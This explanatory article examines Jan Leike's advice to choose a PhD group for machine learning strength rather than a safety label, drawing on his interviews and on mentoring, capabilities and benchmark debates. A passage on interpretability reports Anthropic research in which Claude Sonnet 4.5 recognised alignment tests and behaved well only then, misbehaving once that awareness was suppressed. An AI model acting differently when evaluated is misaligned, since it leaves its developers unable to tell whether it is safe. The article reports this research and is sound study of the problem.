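# Jan Leike's advice to choose a PhD group for machine learning strength, not a safety label

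## What Leike advised in 2018

Jan Leike is a German computer scientist who has worked on AI alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2018, as a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team in London, he gave an interview about how others could get into the same work. His main advice was to learn to do machine learning research first and take up safety once they had the skills. He did not quite say, as readers often take him to, that people choosing a PhD should join the group that trains researchers best, whether or not it calls itself a safety group.

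Machine learning (ML) means building computer systems that learn from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is the main part of AI safety research, the name Leike mostly used in 2018, though he thought it unfortunate. The classic worry, as he described it, is that designers give a powerful system an objective that is easy to write down but is not what they care about, and the system then pursues it very effectively.

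In one project at the time, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of one. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better attempt. The researchers trained a neural network to predict those choices, turned its predictions into a score, and used a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm to train the robot to raise that score. When people stopped giving feedback partway through training, the robot began making movements unlike any in the network's training data, and the network kept giving high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. Diagnosing such a fault takes ordinary ML knowledge, so Leike saw little difference between the training needed by safety researchers and by other ML researchers.

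A PhD is a research degree in which the student spends several years on original work under a supervisor, usually as a member of the supervisor's group. Leike said an ML PhD takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Europe, where applicants need a master's degree first. Students in the United States can leave with a master's after about two years, and industry laboratories sometimes hire students halfway through. Here, a mainstream ML group is one whose stated aim is general ML research, whatever its members think about AI risk. A safety-focused group is one whose stated main purpose is AI safety or alignment.

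### The advice in the interview

Robert Wiblin, director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed Leike for episode 23 of the organisation's podcast. The organisation advises people on how to use their careers to tackle pressing global problems. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published on 16 March 2018, gives a short summary of the advice followed by the transcript.

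Leike first discussed how people can tell whether research suits them. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had told Wiblin in an earlier episode that people should reimplement models from recent papers and see how quickly they managed it. Leike put more weight on whether someone keeps thinking about unanswered questions in their spare time and can explain a new idea clearly to a person who does not yet understand it. He pointed out that DeepMind employed research engineers to do much of the implementation, which left its researchers free to work on conceptual questions. He also did not think the work required a mathematical genius. Theorists need to be very good at mathematics, but someone running experiments can manage with a sound grasp of subjects such as linear algebra and statistics.

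He recommended studying computer science and mathematics as an undergraduate. Physics or another quantitative subject would also do, as long as the student learned the fundamentals, including algorithms, coding and ML. He advised students to choose harder courses over easier ones, and mathematics courses over applied ones, even if the mathematics seemed unrelated to their plans. He said they should start research early and try to publish at least one paper before finishing a master's degree, because a paper gives PhD admissions staff something to judge. They should look for a supervisor who is good at supervising, not necessarily the most famous one, since very famous supervisors usually have little time for students. He suggested meeting people in the field at the top ML conferences (ICML, ICLR and NIPS, now NeurIPS), and reading the papers beforehand to have better questions than everyone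 else.

The next step Leike advised was a PhD in machine learning "or equivalent experience". Employers usually required researchers to have a PhD, but Leike said that "a PhD is not actually the thing we care about". He cared about the research skills that people tend to acquire while getting one. He thought online courses and free papers could teach a good deal of ML, but not how to do research. He named the Google Brain Residency, a training post at one of Google's AI laboratories, as an equivalent. Research engineers did not strictly need a PhD, though they had to be very good at coding. He also mentioned a different route, the theoretical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which a PhD in logic would be the natural preparation, but he expected many of the technical safety researchers of the following years to work in ML.

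Wiblin then asked when someone should switch from mainstream ML questions to safety. Leike answered "when you feel confident that you have the required skills", which might be in the later years of an ML PhD or after it. The people he met more often made the mistake of rushing into safety than of waiting too long. He told them to focus on career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective, and to worry less about doing capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able) along the way.

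This rule is rather loose because it depends on the student's own confidence. Leike offered no outside check, such as a set number of papers or a kind of project the student should be able to run alone. An anxious student could put off the switch indefinitely and an overconfident one could make it in the first year, and both could say they had followed the advice.

He was firmer about people who become independent safety researchers early on. He said they "tend not to be very successful" and that an established path was the better way to get the skills. He gave no figures or cases, so this is his impression, though he was well placed to form one.

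### From the transcript to the slogan

In the interview, Leike does not compare a PhD in a mainstream ML group with one in a safety-focused group, and Wiblin does not ask him to. The advice to choose a group for its ML strength is an inference from several of his remarks, some of which support it more strongly than others.

In his remark about supervisors, Leike was weighing attention against fame. By that test, a small safety group with an attentive supervisor is a better choice than a celebrated ML laboratory whose head is always travelling. The remark looks like the most direct support for the advice on PhD groups, partly because Wiblin and Harris, in their summary, advise readers to publish a paper before applying for a PhD and then to find a supervisor with plenty of time. Anyone who reads only the summary will take this as advice on choosing a PhD supervisor. Leike was answering a question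 about undergraduate degrees, and he added that a good supervisor makes it easier to find out whether research suits you, which is a beginner's concern. His reasoning does carry over fairly well to a PhD, since a student who will depend on one person's feedback for five years has even more reason to care about its quality.

The switching rule is better evidence for the usual reading. Under the rule, a student spends the first years of a PhD on mainstream problems, and those years count as well spent. From there it is easy to conclude that the student should pick the group that offers the best training and leave safety for later. But the rule does not show that a student who works on safety from the first year, in a group that teaches research well, is making a mistake. Leike held that safety problems call for the same tools as other ML problems, so such a student could presumably learn the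 required skills by working on safety.

Of Leike's remarks, his warning about independent research gives the least support to choosing a PhD group for its machine learning strength rather than its safety label. Wiblin had asked about traditional ML paths compared with working alone or in groups of like-minded people outside an institution such as DeepMind. Leike replied only about people working independently. A doctoral student in a university safety group has a supervisor, a department and a thesis to defend, and is on one of the established paths he was recommending.

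It is fair to attribute to Leike the view that research skill should come before a specialisation in safety. The claim that a stronger ML group is a better choice than one with a safety label comes from his readers. It may still be right, but it needs its own arguments.

### Conditions in 2018

Leike was recruiting when he gave this advice. DeepMind's safety team was small and wanted to grow, but it could not find enough people who had an ML PhD or similar experience and were also keen to work on safety, though plenty had one or the other. He thought the shortage of talent in technical safety was so much larger than the shortage of money that he saw little point in people earning in order to donate. Listeners who already cared about AI risk still needed ML training, so he told them to get it. He might have advised ML students with no interest in safety differently.

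PhD places were hard to get because many senior researchers had left universities for industry, leaving fewer professors to train students as applications surged. Leike reassured those who feared wasting the effort that anyone who did well in an ML PhD would have plenty of options, in safety or elsewhere.

There were also few academic safety groups to join. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, was founded only in 2016. At the end of 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike still described Russell as one of the few computer science professors engaging with long-term questions about AI safety. Most applicants in 2018 would not have had an offer from a safety-focused group. That is probably why the comparison never came up, and it means we can infer very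 little from Leike's silence about which option he would have recommended.

### Leike's own path

Leike's career only partly fits the slogan. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg and earned a master's in computer science, working mainly on software verification. Around 2012, during his master's, he became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, and in how to make it safe. He then did a PhD at the Australian National University in Canberra under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run.

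Leike was thinking about safety before his PhD began, and he picked his topic with AGI in mind. His training was technical and highly theoretical. He told the Future of Life Institute that one of his results was that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of reference universal computer. Another was that a modified version approaches the best possible behaviour over time. He worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, on a third result, about agents that must predict other agents like themselves. Hutter's group was neither a typical ML group nor a safety group in the sense used here.

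Leike finished his PhD in 2016 and then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. He chose it because he still meant to do theory. He changed his mind because of the success of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, and especially because of the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go. There was very little theory of such systems, and it suggested that they shouldn't work, but experiments were possible straight away. He moved to DeepMind and took up empirical work.

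In 2018 Leike called the ML PhD a very good decision and said that Hutter had taught him a lot. By 2019 he also regretted getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but carry over poorly to real systems. His experience is therefore evidence for the value of the general research skill that a PhD can give, but weaker evidence for the value of any particular set of techniques, since he had to set much of his own aside within about a year of graduating.

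### What he said later

In December 2019, by then leading a team at DeepMind, Leike still told the Future of Life Institute that the best qualification for a research scientist was probably a PhD in ML "or something equivalent". A master's or hands-on deep learning experience could be enough for a research engineer, he said. He also wanted people in AI safety to read more of the ML literature and to write papers for ML conferences, instead of the vague blog posts they tended to write, which nobody could easily criticise or build on.

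Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021. In July 2023 the company put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team had about 20 people at the time. In an interview with Filan that month, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike was especially keen to hire ML researchers and engineers who had not worked much on alignment.

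His advice changed most clearly in his second interview with 80,000 Hours, a few weeks after the announcement. He said that the team did not require a PhD, even for research scientists, and he doubted that someone thinking of starting one still had the time: "You should just go work on the problem now." His doubt is reasonable if one accepts the team's target of mid-2027, because an American PhD begun in the autumn of 2023 would end in 2028 or 2029. As alternatives, he suggested spending six months reimplementing ML papers or working as a research engineer at another company.

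Leike still put ML training first. He said ML skills were the core expertise and recruits could learn what they needed to know about alignment on the job. He even thought that having no background in alignment might help, because a newcomer would see the problems afresh. He advised people who were not ready for the team to keep building skills and career capital, and to switch later. As in 2018, he was describing what his own team needed. A company that can teach its staff alignment has less reason to care where they first encountered it than a student does when choosing whom to learn from.

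In the same interview, Wiblin asked where else a talented person who wanted to switch into technical alignment should apply. Leike named Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then academic labs at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford that he thought were doing good work. He did not rank them against mainstream ML groups, but he clearly didn't consider a university group's focus on alignment a reason to avoid it.

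Leike later moved to Anthropic, where, according to his homepage, he co-led the Alignment Science team. In May 2026, Leike (2026) announced that he was starting a new research project there and commented that alignment is only one of many things needed for AGI to go well. By September, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead.

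Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, gives no career advice but describes a job that has changed a lot since 2018. Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. Claude had also passed the interview in which the alignment team asks candidates to brainstorm research ideas. Leike thought research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work, might be the hardest part to automate, though he estimated that his team spent very little of its time on such judgments. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up between 10 and 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

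## The case for putting machine learning training first

The case for choosing a PhD group by the quality of its ML training rests on the claims that alignment research takes mostly the same skills as other ML research, and that people learn those skills by doing research under someone already good at it. If both are true, a student loses little by spending a few years on ordinary ML problems, but may lose a lot by spending them with a weak supervisor.

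### Safety questions as ML questions

In the 2018 transcript that Wiblin and Harris published, Leike says that anyone who can already do ML research should have all the skills that safety research needs, because researchers approach both "with the same tools". His backflip project illustrates this. Wiblin asked whether the scoring network could learn to detect when a movement was unfamiliar. Leike suggested anomaly detection, which ML researchers had worked on for years. His team had not tried it and he was unsure how well it would scale, but a student with a broad ML education would at least have known about that research.

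Leike held to this view later. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which he and Sutskever announced their team, describes the team's task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". It was a recruitment notice, so it probably overstates this somewhat.

Leike was more careful when he spoke to Filan that month. He said that part of alignment work resembles the work of making AI systems more capable, since it involves implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other part is deciding what to do, such as which experiments would help people supervise AI systems on tasks they find hard to judge. He thought this second part involved a lot of work because alignment was still "so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions. In April 2026, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes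 research taste to evaluate.

The argument that machine learning skills transfer to safety research is therefore strong for running experiments but weaker for choosing them. Students in a mainstream ML group learn to choose problems, but few supervisors there will ask whether a result would make AI safer.

### What a mentor's feedback is worth

Leike compared doing research to training a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs two neural networks. The generator produces images, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real photographs. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, so it improves very little if the discriminator is poor. Leike said researchers likewise need to be able to tell whether their work is good before they can learn to produce good work. He suggested practising on other people's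 papers by asking what is good about each one, what the authors should have done better and how to extend it.

Research ideas do not come labelled as good or bad, so a student has to run the experiment or ask somebody who can guess the outcome. Asking is much faster, according to a 2024 post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan that mainly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, the founder of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Gleave is writing about research leads, who choose research questions and decide how to respond to results. He does not think everyone in AI safety needs a PhD. He thinks someone who wants to be a research contributor, mainly carrying out projects that others have proposed, will learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

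Gleave estimates that testing an idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should be able to tell almost immediately how promising it is. At that rate, a student can test ten ideas in five years. If the student also brings a mentor a new idea every week, for 50 weeks a year, they get feedback on 250 ideas over the same period.

A mentor's verdict on an idea is less reliable than an experimental result. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that each idea either works or fails, and that the mentor predicts which correctly with probability *p*, making errors at random. The wrong verdicts cancel some of the right ones, so any feature that makes ideas more likely to work shows up in the verdicts at only 2*p* − 1 times its true strength. The number of examples needed to spot a pattern grows with the inverse square of its strength, so each verdict is worth about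 (2*p* − 1)² of a clear result. If the mentor is right 75 per cent of the time, 250 verdicts are worth about 62 results. At 60 per cent they are worth ten, which still doubles what the student learns from experiments alone, and at 50 per cent they are worth nothing.

Experts may be closer to the bottom of that range than Gleave's argument suggests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of two competing methods from published papers had done better on a set of standard tests. For 45 such pairs in language processing, they recruited five people with relevant backgrounds for each topic. The majority picked the winner 48.9 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Counting only the best performer on each topic raised the figure to 60 per cent, but this overstates the experts' ability because Wen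 and colleagues chose the best performers using the same 45 pairs. The sample was small, the pairs came from a deliberately difficult subset, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment. A supervisor who knows the project and can question the student should do better, but the student will probably still need to run experiments.

Safety proposals are even harder to judge, because often no experiment can settle which of two is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) could therefore measure only how often experienced safety researchers agreed with one another. They agreed 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68 per cent of the time on judgments they made after discussion and were strongly confident in. A student whose only feedback on safety ideas is one mentor's quick verdict may be learning little more than that mentor's preferences. This is a reason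 to start on mainstream problems, where an experiment can eventually show that the mentor was wrong.

The calculation leaves out the mentor's reasons, which Gleave thinks students should learn along with the verdicts. In the study by Baig and colleagues, some researchers disagreed about how well a technique would work, while others had misread the proposal. A student who heard only the verdict would not know which had happened. The calculation also assumes random errors, but mentors have biases that students can pick up. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgments of many good researchers, including postdocs and senior students, and to notice where those judgments differ.

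Leike says it matters enormously where someone does a PhD, because mediocre colleagues have much less to teach. He also thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. At one idea per meeting, that schedule would halve the 250 verdicts. A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was more pessimistic, and guessed that students usually spend under 1 per cent of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. But 1 per cent of five years of 40-hour weeks is about 100 hours, or 24 minutes a week, which is enough to discuss one idea.

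This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether a group calls itself a safety group. It is a reason to choose a mainstream group only if mainstream groups have more of the good mentors, which they probably do. Gleave points out that professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience and are comparable to senior team leads at the leading companies. Another commenter worried that the academics willing to supervise PhDs in AI safety were leaving for industry.

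Gleave also values the routine habits that he says a PhD will "absolutely drill into you". Students learn to compare a new method with a baseline (an existing or simpler method), since a good score means little if the baseline does as well. They learn to repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices, and to report confidence intervals, which show how far a result might be due to chance. He finds these basics "remarkably often missing" from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. In 2018, Leike noted that the same trial-and-error learning algorithm, run with ten seeds, can perform very differently from one run to the next, so a result from a single run may be due to luck.

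### Critch's two steps

Andrew Critch, a researcher concerned with existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), gave similar advice in an email that appeared in 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. He advises students first to get into a good graduate school for AI research and learn whatever improves their own understanding of safety. He tells them not to worry about contributing to safety yet, and not to claim that they are. Their early papers may be of little use to anyone else, which he thinks is fine because the value lies in what students learn by writing them. Once they know enough to contribute, he advises them to concentrate on safety research that other people would find useful.

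Critch and Leike both advise building skill before trying to contribute to safety, and both are relaxed about beginners doing capabilities research. They also let the student judge when to switch to safety work. Leike's advice would allow any project that teaches research well. But Critch wants an interest in safety to guide the learning from the start, so a student following him would look for a project that also fills a gap in their understanding of safety. A mainstream group can suit either approach if the supervisor allows some choice of project.

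### The worry about speeding up capabilities

A student in a mainstream ML group may help make AI systems more powerful before anyone knows how to make them safe. Leike called this concern overemphasised in 2018 but did not say why. He came closer to an argument in 2023, when he told Filan that far more people were working on capabilities than on alignment. He reasoned that if AI tools took over the same tasks in both fields, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. The same reasoning can apply to students. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher. An average year's work would then speed up capabilities one-fiftieth as much as it would speed up alignment, so a student could offset four years of capabilities research with about a month of alignment research.

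That works for average researchers, but a few people sometimes matter a lot, and the best evidence comes from Leike's own field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, as in the backflip project. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that only three to five people had been working on it two years earlier. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew a rush of people into AI. When Wiblin raised this, Leike said it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. He added that the public would eventually have noticed the progress in language models anyway, and that he was glad people were now discussing the risks.

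Leike denied that RLHF had advanced capabilities. He argued that the models already had the abilities, and that RLHF got them to use those abilities for whatever people asked. He noted that RLHF used less than 2 per cent as much computing power as GPT-3's initial training, and an even smaller share for GPT-4. He may well be right about what the models learned, but RLHF could still have sped up AI development, because a model that does what people ask will attract users and investment whether or not its abilities are new.

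ChatGPT is a serious problem for Leike's view that the concern about speeding up AI is overblown, but it is not a reason to join a safety-focused group, because the researchers who developed RLHF, the method used to train it, were working on alignment. A student who wants to avoid speeding up AI has to consider the likely effects of each project rather than rely on the group's label.

This can be difficult even for a single project. A commenter on Critch's advice gave the example of data efficiency, or getting ML systems to learn from fewer examples. It is an established mainstream topic and looks like capabilities research. But an AI system that needs enormous amounts of data to learn what people value would be slow to align, and developers racing one another might skip part of that work. A system that could infer what someone wants from a few examples would also be easier to instruct safely.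 The commenter saw arguments on both sides and did not settle the matter. Greater data efficiency would also make a dangerous system cheaper to build.

### Passing off capabilities work as safety work

When the line is this blurred, people can easily persuade themselves that whatever they are doing helps with safety. Critch feared this more than any small push to capabilities. He had met environmentalists who studied the roots of an arbitrary tree species and said they were working on climate change. When he asked how the work would help, they said it seemed relevant somehow or gave a long chain of maybes. He contrasted them with scientists who had estimated, at least roughly, their chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the atmosphere. If people who care about AI risk go into capabilities research and behave like the tree researchers, he argued, companies will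 fill up with staff who are "concerned about safety" while very little safety work gets done.

He made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build the skills they will need for safety work, and most PhD students fit that description. A student can avoid the self-deception by calling the work training. This may be easier in a mainstream ML group, where nobody expects a student to explain how a paper on image recognition reduces AI risk, than in a safety-focused group, where the student's standing may depend on such an explanation.

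The exception no longer applies once the student can contribute. Someone who takes a capabilities job after the PhD and still calls it preparation is doing what Critch warned about.

### PhDs that teach bad methods

One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues objected that many PhDs do active harm by teaching students bad ways of drawing conclusions and a style of writing meant to sound clever, and sometimes by giving them reasons to commit fraud. The commenter accepted that good PhDs exist, but thought almost any other job would prepare someone better for research than a PhD under an adviser who does not produce clear, honest work.

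Gleave agreed with much of this. He said some labs put publishing above everything or ignore fraud, and advised applicants to study an adviser's research and ask the adviser's students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he thought a PhD under a flawed adviser could still teach the basics, such as baselines and repeated runs, because students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review. Most people he had seen do such PhDs had become fine researchers, though he admitted that admissions committees might have picked people who would have done well anywhere.

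Both were arguing from experience, so the exchange does not show how common bad training is. But they agreed that applicants should look for an adviser who does honest work, and a safety label does not seem to be a good sign of one.

Others in the thread said companies also train researchers. One person with no undergraduate degree had published ML papers without much mentorship, then joined OpenAI, where a manager regularly guided them. The commenter called the case unusual, but it supports Leike's view that the training matters more than the degree.

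### The charge of insularity

Safety researchers can also pick up bad habits outside universities. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, Celia Ford wrote that much of the field's work had moved into companies and non-profits, whose researchers often share funders, offices and friends. She reported that academics in language processing were frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The academics complained that the newcomers paid little attention to mainstream conferences and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

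If this is right, a student from a strong mainstream group has a clear advantage, because they will know more of the earlier work and will have faced reviewers who do not already share their worries about AI. Leike also wanted outside scrutiny for his own team. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that it is easy to convince yourself you have done well at something you care about, and that his team would have to persuade external experts that it had solved alignment.

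But the complaint is mostly about people who trained outside universities. Doctoral students in university safety groups usually submit papers to the same ML conferences as everyone else. The isolation also has practical advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in such a fast-moving field.

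David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ML venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write ML papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. A PhD in a mainstream ML group would teach them how to write ML papers, though it might not make them want to publish.

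## The case for joining a group that works on safety

An applicant might call a university group a safety group because of its name, its research topics, or its members' concern about the dangers of AI. These often go together, but the name doesn't always show what a group works on. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR) is a mainstream ML group, yet its 2026 PhD graduates worked on AI safety as well as robotics, computer vision and healthcare (BAIR, 2026). Stanford has a group with safety in its name, but its *Our People* lists members who work on robot perception, the verification of nonlinear systems and online misinformation as well as alignment.

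A safety label alone does little to help a student. Most arguments for joining a safety group depend on the people in it, but the argument for starting safety work early depends on the topics the group studies.

### Judging whether a result matters

Gleave and colleagues think most people who want to become research leads should do a PhD, but they also give the strongest argument against doing one among people with no interest in safety. They think a PhD trains students very well to predict whether a project will work, but very poorly to judge whether its result would matter for safety. That judgment requires a theory of impact, which is an account of how a piece of research would make AI safer if it succeeded. They make an exception for programmes where other students or academics care about alignment, because a student there will probably get practice at evaluating such theories.

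Research on sparse autoencoders shows that good ML work can have a weak theory of impact. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers attach to a language model. It is trained to represent the numbers inside the model at some stage of processing as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can understand, which would make it easier to see what the model is doing.

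Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this technique and looked back on that work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team had measured progress mainly by how little error the rebuilt numbers introduced for a given number of active features, and had found designs that lowered this error. That was progress by ordinary ML standards, but the researchers could not say what a lower error meant for safety, or how low it had to be before the features were useful.

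The team learned more by trying to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built on the features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model. The team decided that this did not justify the effort the field was putting in, and moved on to other work.

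The team contrasted this with a project at Anthropic that began from a safety problem. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The project's theory of impact is short, because developers cannot tell whether a model is safe if it behaves differently when they test it.

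This history supports the claim that judging impact is a separate skill, but counts against the claim that safety colleagues will teach it. The Google DeepMind researchers worked on safety, but still spent months improving a number they later could not interpret. A student in such a group is more likely to hear people ask how a project would help, though perhaps not before months of work.

A safety topic is no guarantee either. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capabilities benchmarks and combined them into a single capabilities score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking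 on each safety benchmark.

MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capabilities. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5 per cent with one another. A student could therefore spend years raising an "alignment" score that would have risen anyway as companies trained larger models. The underlying problem may still be important, but the student needs some reason besides the score to think the work helps. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct from capabilities, so asking a sympathetic colleague may not be enough.

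### The supervisor's interests and the student's own

An adviser's interests affect which projects a student can do. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) strongly encouraged PhD students to work on beneficial AI at least part-time. He thought most advisers would allow this, especially later in the PhD, but told applicants to check first.

A student's interests may change during a PhD. In *how to phd*, an MIT graduate student who works on catastrophic biological risks warns that academic incentives "will poison your brain". Universities reward publications and prestige, and the MIT student thinks even the best people gradually come to want those things for their own sake. Someone who starts a PhD to build career capital could therefore finish it less useful than before, having lost track of what matters and fallen five years behind the people working on the problem. To prevent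 this, the MIT student recommends deciding beforehand what the PhD is for and staying in close touch with people who share that aim.

A fourth-year ML PhD student at Berkeley replied that incentives are bad everywhere. The student had worked in quantitative finance and knew of a firm that paid each group according to its profits divided by the risk of its own strategies. The groups swapped strategies, so each looked less risky and earned more while the firm's total risk stayed the same. By comparison, a PhD student has several years of unusual freedom and then has to convince a panel, largely of their own choosing, that the work was worth a doctorate. The Berkeley student advised deciding what to work on and then finding a place where the incentives happen to allow it.

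Both students generalised from their own experience, and the first was in a different field. Their disagreement is also less relevant to the choice of group than it seems, because students in university safety groups need publications too. The advantage of a safety group is that somebody may notice when a project no longer serves its purpose. But safety research has its own fashions, such as the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, and a student can just as easily lose sight of a project's purpose by following those.

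### Contacts, money and an earlier start

One practical benefit of joining a safety group is the chance to meet future collaborators and employers, whom a student in a department with no interest in safety has to find alone. For example, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

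Funding for safety research is less closely tied to the group. The Future of Life Institute offers PhD fellowships in AI safety and helps applicants find a faculty mentor. It also funds graduate students and postdocs of professors who join its community and work on existential safety, whatever their group is called. Through *The Alignment Project*, an international coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £1 million for alignment research. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Canada, announced that two of its established researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, had won grants from the programme. A professor in a mainstream group who wants to do a safety project can now get money for it.

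A student whose group already studies safety can also start contributing sooner. One commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues thought that people worried about existential risk should generally not do a PhD unless it contributes directly to alignment. Another said that a student gives up much more by choosing a PhD over a job at a safety organisation if the PhD is on something unrelated. 80,000 Hours takes a milder view in its career guide *AI safety technical research*. It thinks that, other things being equal, a topic that seems useful for safety is probably better for the student's career and may do some good in itself.

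The value of an early start depends on how quickly students improve. Gleave pointed out that they are likely to be much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the beginning, so it may be better to concentrate on learning at first. Suppose a student's yearly output over a five-year PhD grows in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5. Spending the first two years on mainstream problems would give up 3 parts out of 15, or a fifth of the safety research the student could have done. If better training in those two years raises the student's output in the last three years by at least a quarter, the student makes up the loss by graduation. If a safety group would have trained the student equally well, there is no such gain to offset the loss.

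### Supervisor or university?

A software engineer who had decided to apply for PhDs listed a dozen universities in the comments on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 post, and asked whether any were missing. Someone replied, praising Berkeley, Boston and Toronto for their safety communities but advising the applicant to think more about advisers with similar interests than about universities.

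Gleave had given rather different advice in 2020, telling applicants to put the quality of the programme above the freedom to work on topics they considered important. He thought it was probably worth taking a year or two to gain research experience if their first applications brought no offer from a top group. He argued that only the top universities have professors covering the whole range of AI, and that students very often change topics once they know the field better.

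The two pieces of advice conflict only when the interested supervisor is in a weaker department. In that case, it matters how settled the applicant's interests are. A student who joins a small department for one professor's work on a topic such as interpretability may have nobody else to work with if they lose confidence in it. The DeepMind team's experience suggests that this can happen even to people who chose their topic carefully.

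For applicants with no interested supervisor, AI Safety Support held a panel in November 2021 with four PhD students working on AI safety. One of them, Pablo Moreno, was at a university where hardly anyone knew about the subject. He recommended finding a good supervisor who was open to new topics and would let students attend safety events elsewhere. If direct safety work was impossible, he would choose a supervisor who could teach skills needed for safety work later, such as reinforcement learning.

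Another panellist, Stephen Casper, thought applicants could give too much weight to finding a supervisor who worked explicitly on safety, and too little to the other people in the lab. Lewis Hammond agreed that the lab matters, since students of a busy or famous professor may get most of their supervision from postdocs. He wished he had found out more about his future colleagues before accepting his place. Casper has since published often with the Algorithmic Alignment Group, the safety-focused group Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs at MIT, and its *Research* page for 2025 includes several of his papers. His advice may still be right, but his own career is little evidence that the supervisor's interests are unimportant.

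### Safety groups in 2026

Applicants have far more choice than they did in 2018. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says there is no shortage of students.

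CHAI is the oldest of the main university groups, and its faculty have strong records outside safety. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. CHAI's *Our People* also lists Bart Selman, who has more than 100 publications and six best-paper awards, and Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor who belongs to both CHAI and BAIR. CHAI is hard to separate from BAIR, the mainstream lab, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes it as embedded there. CHAI's former PhD students include Gleave; Rohin Shah, who went to DeepMind's safety team; and Hadfield-Menell, who became a professor at MIT. These are some of its best-known graduates, so their careers may not be typical.

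Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor, and his Algorithmic Alignment Group studies the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and how society oversees AI. As a student he helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants by interacting with them. The group says it works within MIT's main computer science and AI laboratory, so its students also have mainstream researchers close by.

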